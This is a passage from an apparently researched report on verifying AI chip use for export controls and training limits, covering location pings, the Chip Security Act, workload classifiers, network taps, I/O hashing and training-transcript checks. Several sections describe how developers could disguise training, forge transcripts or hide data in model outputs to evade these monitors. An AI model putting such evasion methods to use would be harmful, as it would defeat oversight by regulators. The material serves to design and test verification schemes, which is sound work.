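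The owner could record a single fingerprint and replay it, so the test starts from a number called a seed, which determines the delays in the race and therefore the fingerprint. The manufacturer would record the fingerprints for many different seeds before selling the chip. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, compare the answer with the record, and never use that seed again.

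Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran each of two seeds ten times per chip, for 480 runs in total. Eight of every ten runs served as the record and the other two as the later check. Matching each new fingerprint to the closest one on record identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match from a pair of runs raised accuracy to 100 percent.

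Because so few chips were tested, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure extends down to 98.5 percent. An error rate of 1.2 percent, as in the single runs, would mean 1,200 mistakes in one check of 100,000 chips. Tee and Happel expect that each chip would need more fingerprints as the number of chips grows. They also have not yet established whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, is moved or gets hotter.

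Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract before it can calculate a distance. A run that finishes 1 percent sooner than expected frees 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel through 2,900 km of fibre and back. The computation would therefore have to take almost exactly the same time on every run, and owners would have to be unable to speed it up. The experiment measured how well fingerprints identify chips, but it didn't test whether they can support such precise timing.

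The fingerprints also have to come from the real chip before anyone can tamper with it. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, recording the fingerprints would take about 100 minutes per chip, which is inconvenient for a factory but possible. For chips already abroad, the verifier would have to trust the owner to present the right chip at registration.

### The Chip Security Act

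No US law yet requires exporters to verify a chip's location after sale. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, outlined an early plan in 2025. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he wanted regulators to require tracking and to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. That May, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which included the tracking requirement but not the startup restriction. Eight House members from both parties, including Foster, introduced a companion bill on 15 May.

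The 2025 bill covered the most advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification before export. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act. Its "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, according to the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Periodic audits at the buyer's site count, so a company could comply without using pings. This version also extends the deadline to one year and requires the mechanism to work only "to the maximum extent practicable".

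Rehman, a blogger who opposes the delay, also objects to the word "periodic", because a scheduled inspection gives the owner time to rearrange the chips. The definition does not require inspections to be random or at short notice, but the Commerce Department could add that requirement when it writes the detailed rules.

It is less clear who would choose the mechanism. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which the conservative Heritage Foundation published in support of the bill, presents the bill as leaving the choice to companies. Rehman thinks the Commerce Department would choose. The bill tells the department to require a mechanism, so the department could probably pick one or accept several. CSET recommends letting companies use any method that meets its criteria for a trial period, after which BIS could require the best ones.

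The bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that would hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a set area. The clause prevents the government from using this law to demand a kill switch, but it does not stop a manufacturer from building one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it says that the wording prohibits kill switches.

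In late 2026 the measure became part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text came out on 8 December. It includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The tracking language comes from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*).

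The House had passed its own earlier defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, largely along party lines, but that vote concerned $1.15 trillion of military spending. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expected all three chip measures in the new text to pass by the end of the year (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). If the committee's one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

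### Is it feasible, and is it a backdoor?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that real-time tracking could not work at scale, because chips sit inside servers within complicated networks and checking them would require vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation from other countries.

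It is fair to call location verification "untested", because nobody has run the ping-based method on a large stock of chips whose owners had reason to cheat. Calling it "infeasible" is harder to defend after the H100 prototype, especially as the bill would allow site visits. Export enforcement also does not need real-time tracking, because a weekly check would be enough to notice that a shipment had disappeared.

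Nvidia may have been less doubtful than its industry association. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had responded to the proposed safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is not a neutral source because he wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's later actions are consistent with his account.

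In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence, and presented it as an optional tool for keeping chips running well. A program on each server sends information about the chips to a cloud service, which can also check their identity by attestation. Nvidia stressed at the time that the service contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*.

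A year later, Nvidia was promoting the software for its ability to track chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive Jensen Huang faced questions in Congress, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the software. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips.

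That is a small share of the world's AI chips, and less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but not to the universities and traders that C4ADS found buying restricted chips directly. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100 and H200. This appears to be a limit of the service rather than the chips, because the H100 has the necessary key and the prototype ran on one.

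Attestation also shows only which chip is replying. To find out where the chip is, someone has to visit it or time its reply from a place the owner does not control. If the location comes from the customer's own records, Fleet Intelligence is closer to the inventory software that CSET considers insecure. Because Nvidia runs the service, it also does not meet CSET's recommendation that an independent body do the checking.

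Huang's public position has also changed. In May 2025 he told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he described Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but said that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). McGuire was more struck that Huang did not give a number when senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

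The other main objection is about security. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals to track chips. The regulator published no evidence, and Nvidia denied the accusation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the unusual result that Nvidia and the Chinese government both opposed the American bill.

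A reply to a ping reveals only a signed number and, through its timing, the chip's rough location. IAPS emphasises that the owner has to take part, so the method does not allow secret surveillance. Fleet Intelligence sends considerably more, including data on performance, power use and configuration.

Still, the worry has some basis. An attacker might exploit any software that communicates with the outside, and a central list of the locations of the world's AI chips would be valuable to steal. Foreign buyers also have to trust that a later update will not add a kill switch, whatever the current law requires. A published design that outsiders can inspect would address much of the technical concern, but it would do less to persuade a government that already assumes American chips are compromised or wants its companies to buy Chinese ones.

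### What a confirmed location leaves open

A chip can be where it should be and still be used by someone the rules are meant to exclude. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would get the same signed reply, with the same timing, in both cases.

Megaspeed is a real example of this problem. McGuire writes that the company had no customers, almost no money and no experience of running data centres when it became an official Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

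Location checks might have settled the dispute over how many of Megaspeed's chips were missing. But they would not have revealed any chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and that Alibaba was using over the internet. BIS would have needed Megaspeed's customer records to find those.

Location checks provide even less of the evidence needed to verify a limit on training. A ping cannot show whether a chip is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions, or whether it is connected to ten other chips or ten thousand. That evidence has to come from inside the data centre.

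## Seeing what a declared data centre is computing

Cloud companies already collect some evidence of how customers use their chips. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six of these companies and proposed that regulators use their records. The companies know which chips each customer rents, for how many hours, and how those chips are networked. They also measure power use and traffic between servers to find faults. They do not normally keep or inspect a customer's code, training data or weights.

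Other methods need new software or equipment. None of those below requires the verifier to read the model or its training data, but each reveals some information.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The most compute a customer could have used | Code, data, weights and the purpose of the work |
| Identity checks | Who rents the chips, and who owns that company | Everything about the work |
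| Readings from the chip's own sensors | Whether the work is probably training | Code, data and weights, but perhaps not the type of model |
| Power probe outside the chip | The same, from equipment the owner does not control | Code and data, but very detailed recordings could expose more |
| Network tap that measures volume | How much data moves between machines, and when | The contents of the traffic |
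| Fingerprints of all traffic | Whether records shown later match what really passed | The traffic itself, which only a secure facility sees |

### Adding up a customer's compute

A cloud company can estimate a customer's compute from its billing records by multiplying the number of chips by the time they were used, their peak speed and their utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A cautious company would assume that the chips ran at full speed, in which case reaching the threshold takes 28 million chip-hours, or 14 million with 8-bit arithmetic. A customer that used fewer than 14 million chip-hours cannot have reached the threshold on that company's H100s alone.

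Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for companies to add up chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold. If the warning came at half of the 28 million chip-hours, a customer with 20,000 H100s would trigger it after 29 days. At 40 percent utilisation, that customer would have performed only a fifth of 10^26 FLOP by then, and the regulator would have almost four months to ask what the chips were doing before the customer reached the full amount.

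A data centre's total chip-hours set an upper limit on the size of any single training run there. The same chip-hours could have gone into one large model, fifty small ones or a busy chatbot. Network records narrow the possibilities, because chips with no fast link between them are unlikely to be sharing an ordinary training run. Readings of how busy each chip was make the estimate of how much computing was done more precise. Power use helps less, since it does not rise in proportion to the arithmetic performed.

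### Identity checks and divided records

These totals are for individual accounts, and a customer can open an account under a false name or through a shell company. For the few customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests the checks that banks make on high-risk clients, including reports on who ultimately owns the company.

In June 2026, CNAS (2026) wrote that American cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or share the results with the government. The export rule that took effect in November gives some of them a reason to find out whether a customer is headquartered in China. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further by treating remote use of chips as an export. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), rules based on the bill would require cloud companies to confirm that buyers and end users were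 either unrestricted or licensed.

A customer can also divide a training run among several providers, one after another or at the same time. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that every provider report large jobs to a central body, which would add up each customer's compute. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that all of them check identities and share reports, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Splitting the run into pieces small enough to escape notice might stretch it to three years or more, and by then the model would be behind the frontier.

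Seferis and Fist base this conclusion on scenarios, without a trial on real records. The assumption about shared reports looks the weakest, because American, European and Chinese providers would have to report to the same body. Without shared reports, parallel runs are especially hard to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the sites training INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. A provider could check how much data a cluster sends and to which addresses, but it would see only its own end of the exchange.

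A company that trains in its own data centre has similar records but no independent provider to hand them over. *Governing Through the Cloud* would place the same duties on these companies. It also recommends extra outside scrutiny where a developer has close financial ties to its provider, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, because both could gain from a false report. Nobody would collect records from privately held clusters that are each too small to require registration, and Rahman (2026) studies training on such clusters in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

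### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a chip is doing from measurements such as its power and memory use. This is possible because inference needs only the forward pass through the model (2 FLOP per parameter for each token), while training also needs the backward pass (another 4 FLOP) and an update to the weights. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic and energy as inference for the same amount of text.

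A verifier usually does not know how much text a model has processed, so the pattern of chip use and network traffic over time also matters. Large training runs keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Inference constantly exchanges data with customers, and its load follows their demand. Scientific simulations can look more like training, since they also occupy many chips for long periods. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that suggests measuring the share of instructions that multiply and add, which helps distinguish AI work.

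The most quoted result in this field is 95 percent accuracy in telling, from seven sensor readings, which of 26 neural network variants a job was training. Ansari presents it as accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model architectures, but every job in the data was a training job, so the experiments did not test whether training can be distinguished from other work. The data come from the MIT Supercloud, a university supercomputer. Tang, Chen and colleagues released them in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), which covers 3,430 labelled jobs on Nvidia V100 chips. The 26 variants belong to ten families, and most of the jobs trained networks that analyse images.

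Tang and colleagues reached 93 percent accuracy using about a minute of data per job. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used summaries of the whole job and exceeded 95 percent. They appear to have divided the data by chip, not by job, so recordings from one job could be in both the training and the test set, which would make the task easier. The labelled data also contained no inference or scientific computing that a classifier could mistake for training. The result still suggests that sensor readings can reveal what type of model a developer is training, which the developer may want to keep secret.

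Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a verifier could detect training from data that chips already report. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including 867 training runs and 352 inference runs. The rest were other work, such as simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They read nine values from the chips every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. For undisguised work, it was more than 99 percent accurate even on a type of chip absent from its training data.

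About 3 percent of the jobs that were not training still set off an alarm. A cloud company running 1,000 such jobs a month would get about 30 false alarms. That is manageable if the company first asks the customer about each one, but much less so if it reports each one straight to the government. The company could require a higher score before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

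### When the user is trying to deceive

A classifier's accuracy on honest work is a poor guide to its accuracy on disguised work, because it learns whatever patterns separate the examples it sees, and many of those are easy to change. To measure the effect, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. The first version, trained only on honest work, caught anywhere from none to all of the disguised runs, depending on the disguise. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had already seen.

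In a harder test, the classifier faced disguises it had not seen before and caught an average of 92 percent across all 20 families. It caught between 43 and 87 percent of the most difficult family, which was designed by someone with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The average is not very reassuring, because a developer with something to hide would choose the disguise that works best.

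Two findings favour the verifier. First, disguised training across several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6 percent or better, because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable ways. This case is the more relevant one because frontier training uses many thousands of chips, although the largest machines in the experiment had only eight. Second, disguises slow training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that four of them slowed it by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time.

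In both studies, training was hardest to detect when it was disguised by mixing inference with low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small addition to the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation limits what a model can learn, so it is a poor way to build a frontier model from scratch, but it could still add skills to an existing model.

All these results depend on the readings being real. Software reads the chip's sensors, and whoever controls the machine could replace the readings with invented ones or a recording of permitted work. A cloud company can mostly rule this out for its customers because it runs the underlying system, but a government checking a data centre's owner cannot. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if the chips protect and sign the readings (discussed in the section on chips that meter their own use).

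### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful, because the many attempts a model writes before each adjustment of its weights are ordinary inference. Suppose a model writes eight attempts of equal length and learns from one of them. Writing takes 8 × 2 = 16 FLOP per parameter for each token of length, and learning takes 6, so inference makes up 73 percent of the arithmetic in the training run. Even a perfect classifier could therefore label most of the chips in a training run as doing inference.

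A small amount of training can also have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet o1 did far better on science and mathematics tests. A verifier that overlooks a small amount of training among a lot of inference could therefore miss the most important part of the workload. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings include three kinds of training but no reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures do not cover this kind of training.

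To recognise reinforcement learning, a verifier has to look at how machines work together. The machines that generate attempts at tasks need fresh copies of the weights as the model improves, and their output goes to a training system instead of to customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers this problem under a rule that permits only inference. Limits on network traffic would slow the delivery of new weights, but according to the essay, developers could probably work around existing proposals. A stricter option is to make developers account for more than 95 percent of their computation, which would leave less than 5 percent for generating attempts in secret.

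### Measuring power from outside

A verifier can use its own sensors instead of relying on the chip's. The simplest option is the data centre's electricity meter, which gives a rough idea of how much computation could be going on. Ansari warns that its readings cannot be used to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and found no published figures on false alarms as of April 2026.

Gargiulo and Kulp have since measured error rates for a single chip. They clipped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of honest work, covering 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the update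 to the weights, when the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory.

They then recorded 680 runs in which training was disguised as inference in one of four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the runs for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent when low-rank adaptation was mixed with inference. Adding a rule based on the characteristic drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp designed that rule with this disguise in mind, so 48 to 88 percent is a better guide to how the method would do against a new one.

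The experiment used one chip, models of at most 21 billion parameters, and recordings that each contained at least one complete update to the weights. In a run with longer gaps between updates, a five-second recording could miss the most useful signal, so a verifier would need to record for longer. Someone also has to install the probes and make sure nobody interferes with them. Inspectors could monitor a random sample of chips, provided the owner could not move work away from the sample.

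A probe this sensitive could also collect too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such physical measurements to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. But their classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, about 39,000 a second. A verifier could agree to record at the lower rate, although nobody has yet shown how much information that would protect.

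### Tapping the network

A network tap copies or measures the traffic on a cable. Even without reading the contents, it can help distinguish training from inference, because ordinary training needs far more communication. A chip generating 2,000 tokens a second for customers sends out about 0.4 megabytes a second, even with wasteful formatting. Ordinary training of a model with 10 billion parameters moves about 20 gigabytes between groups of chips at every step. Scher and Thiergart have looked at limiting data centres with network equipment that leaves enough bandwidth for inference but too little for ordinary training.

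The difference shrinks when developers use low-communication training. A tap that also records contents gives stronger evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* outlines a system in which the tap logs what goes into a server and what comes out, and a second cluster reruns the work to see whether the outputs match. The developer then has to worry about who can read the log.

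### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026 by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, proposes a way to create such a log without showing it to the verifier. It relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can work out the data from the hash.

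Deciding who supplies the device that calculates the hashes is difficult, because a device from the data centre's owner could leave out traffic from a secret project, while one from the verifier could leak the owner's secrets. A jointly approved chip would not solve this, because a capable state might hide a malicious circuit in it during design or manufacture, and no single inspection technique can rule that out. Cankaya and colleagues therefore let each side watch the other's equipment.

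Their device would stand where the data centre connects to the outside world, at a point where the traffic is normally no longer encrypted. It works in five steps:

1. The owner and the verifier each commit to a random number before seeing the other's. The device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. The device uses these numbers to overwrite parts of each message's address information where somebody could hide a signal.
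3. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
4. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier, through an optical fibre.
5. A passive splitter, which divides the light in the fibre and contains no processor, gives the owner a copy. The owner can then confirm that nothing except hashes is leaving.

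The verifier keeps the hashes, and the owner keeps the full traffic. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility that recomputes the work (the next section explains how). If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Hashing would not keep very short messages secret. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every token and find the one that matched. Computing one hash for every hundred messages removes this problem.

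Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They note that other teams have built equipment that cleans up traffic at that speed, and that stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trades. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

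Storing the records would be affordable. In the worst case considered, 100,000 chips write 200 million tokens a second, at 200 bytes per token. The owner would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 large hard drives costing €22.5 million. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre, though it covers only the drives. More compact records could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

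The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Rerunning a model does not always give the same text, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and an owner could use those differences to carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. It also exceeds the 32 megabits per second that low-communication training needs for a model with 10 billion parameters. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would stop most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published software of this kind that it uses for a large model.

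Separate measures are needed to limit hidden messages going into the data centre and to determine whether the declared work is allowed. The design also assumes that guards or sensors have ruled out every other connection, including radio signals and signals sent through the power lines. Most importantly, a tap at the edge of the data centre can detect the results of a secret training run when they leave, but not the run itself. To detect the run, the verifier also has to account for how the chips inside spent their time.

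## Checking a declared training run

To account for how the chips were used, a verifier can ask the developer for a detailed record of each training run, called a training transcript, and then recompute parts of the run. The transcript contains the training data in the order used, the code and settings, the random seed (a number that fixes every random choice in the run) and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. If the transcript is true, retraining from one checkpoint on the stated data should lead to the next. The verifier can test a small random sample of the segments between checkpoints instead of repeating the whole run.

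### From a chip's memory to a transcript

A developer could write a perfect transcript for one run while its chips performed another. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to tie transcripts to particular chips:

1. At random times, a chip's firmware pauses its work and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The firmware keeps a hash of the copy where only it can write.
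2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run. Before training starts, it commits to the data and settings by recording their hash.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from a registry and inspects them, either on site or at a neutral location. Inspectors check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer names the transcript it belongs to, which the verifier also sees only as hashes.
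5. The developer supplies the full transcript to a trusted cluster with no outside connections. The cluster retrains a few segments and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.
6. The same cluster checks whether the run followed the rules, for example on total compute, types of data or the finished model's test scores.

The snapshots come at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights beforehand. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a slice of it, but even a slice holds millions or billions of numbers that depend on everything in the run. Shavit thinks it is plausible that nobody could construct a second, innocent run ending in the same numbers, but leaves the proof as an open problem.

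Every snapshot needs a transcript, including snapshots from small experiments, because a slice of weights does not reveal the size of the run. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs store in different parts of memory. The firmware cannot reliably recognise work that is not AI training, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first, and the verifier's conclusions would cover only the remaining chips.

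### How many checks are enough

Shavit calculates how many chips the verifier has to inspect. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, the limit is about 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within 30 days. A snapshot taken before the run passed the limit isn't evidence of a violation, so the calculation covers runs that continue to at least twice the limit. The developer would need about 3,800 chips running at full speed, or 3.8 percent of its chips, to perform the second 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips will take at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6 percent chance of holding evidence, and 63 inspections give the verifier a 90 percent chance of finding some.

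That is about 770 inspections a year. A limit of 2.6×10^24 FLOP would require about 3,000, and a limit of 1.3×10^26 FLOP would require only 60. In practice, chips run well below full speed, so a violation would involve more chips than this estimate assumes and be easier to catch.

Shavit estimated that a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That stock is equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 20.2 million at the end of 2025, and the world has probably passed 30 million since then.

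The verifier also has to decide how many segments of a transcript to recompute. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of a run's segments are false, checking 300 at random gives the verifier a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. When the false fraction, f, is small, reaching 95 percent takes about 3/f checks, however long the run is. If only 20 segments in 10,000 are false, or 0.2 percent, the chance with 300 checks falls to 45 percent, and the verifier needs about 1,500 checks to reach 95 percent.

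The amount of computing a check requires depends on the length of the segments. The 500-billion-parameter model from the section on counting compute took 174 days to train on 10,000 H100s. If its transcript has 10,000 segments, recomputing 300 of them takes 3 percent of the original computing. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 52 days to recompute 300 segments and 260 days to recompute 1,500. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments would cut the 52 days to about five, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. At up to 8 terabytes per checkpoint, storage would grow from about 80 petabytes to 800, or from about €1.4 million to €14 million at the hard-drive prices in the previous section.

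*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests that the developer store widely spaced checkpoints. When the verifier selects a segment, the developer reruns it and saves checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then recomputes only a few of the shorter segments between them.

### False transcripts

The idea of checking a run by retraining segments comes from proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who steals the finished weights has no record of the training that produced them, and faking one should cost more than it is worth. A regulated developer is harder to guard against, because it has the true record to work from and might spend more than the original run cost to disguise that run.

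Researchers soon found ways to fake even the original kind of proof. Some false transcripts began from conveniently chosen weights, some included artificial data designed to push the model towards a particular result, and some joined two separate runs, using invented checkpoints to fill the gap between them.

Choi and colleagues designed proof-of-training-data to withstand these forgeries. The developer must derive the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data changes the order completely, so the developer cannot adjust the data afterwards to fit weights it already has.

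Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs little compute and no retraining. A model predicts data it has just been trained on better than other data, and this advantage then partly fades. A checkpoint that followed from the stated data should therefore predict those data unusually well. The researchers tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models. When run on 1 percent of the training data, the tests used about 1.3 percent as much compute as the training itself. They detected joined runs, invented checkpoints, and segments where the developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of the stated data.

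The memory test cannot reveal extra data, because the verifier does not know what to look for. Retraining a segment reveals extra data only if the verifier chooses a segment that contains them. According to Choi and colleagues, a developer who added a modest amount of data in a few segments would probably escape detection. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist until the model produces them. This gap is much bigger now than it was in 2023.

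*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) deals with added data by recording every update. Its software reduces the weights to a small fingerprint before and after each update, and each record must start with the fingerprint that ended the previous one. The software also replays a random 1 percent of updates in full. A single false update has a 1 percent chance of being replayed, but if there are 300, the chance that at least one is replayed rises to 95 percent. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time when the amounts were large enough to corrupt a model. Training took up to 19 percent longer.

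The weak point is that the software runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma chose this setup to keep the cost down. They scramble the program and assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. This may be good enough for a scientific competition, one of the uses they have in mind, but a treaty partner would want a secure processor or a separate machine.

### Why the same computation gives different results

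Retraining an honest segment rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the last 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

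*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons a rerun can differ from the original. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same seed. The software setting that makes a run repeatable on one machine does not solve this, because the verifier may be using another kind of machine.

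A verifier can allow for these differences by measuring how far apart honest repetitions of a segment end up and accepting a checkpoint that falls within that distance. Honest developers fail if this tolerance is too tight, while some false segments pass if it is too loose. If 1 percent of segments are false and the test recognises only half of them, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of detecting at least one, instead of 95 percent. *OVIG* (2026) warns that forgers can exploit loose tolerances, especially over long segments, and proposes comparing the gradients (the corrections to the weights) instead of only the distance between final weights.

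The alternative is to make the arithmetic exactly reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote software that performs every sum in a fixed order and rounds the same way on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They used it to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine and should get the same result to the last bit, so no tolerance is necessary.

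But training was about five times slower than with standard software. At that rate, the 174-day run would take almost two and a half years, which no frontier developer would accept voluntarily. Other work suggests that the penalty could be smaller. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with almost no change in accuracy. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the developer's software unchanged and adapts the verifier's calculations to match. It identifies how three generations of Nvidia chips round and order the arithmetic in matrix multiplications, and reproduces the results exactly on an ordinary processor. Ordinary processors are far slower, so this method suits spot checks. A full replay would also have to reproduce the other operations and the exchanges between chips.

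### Checking inference

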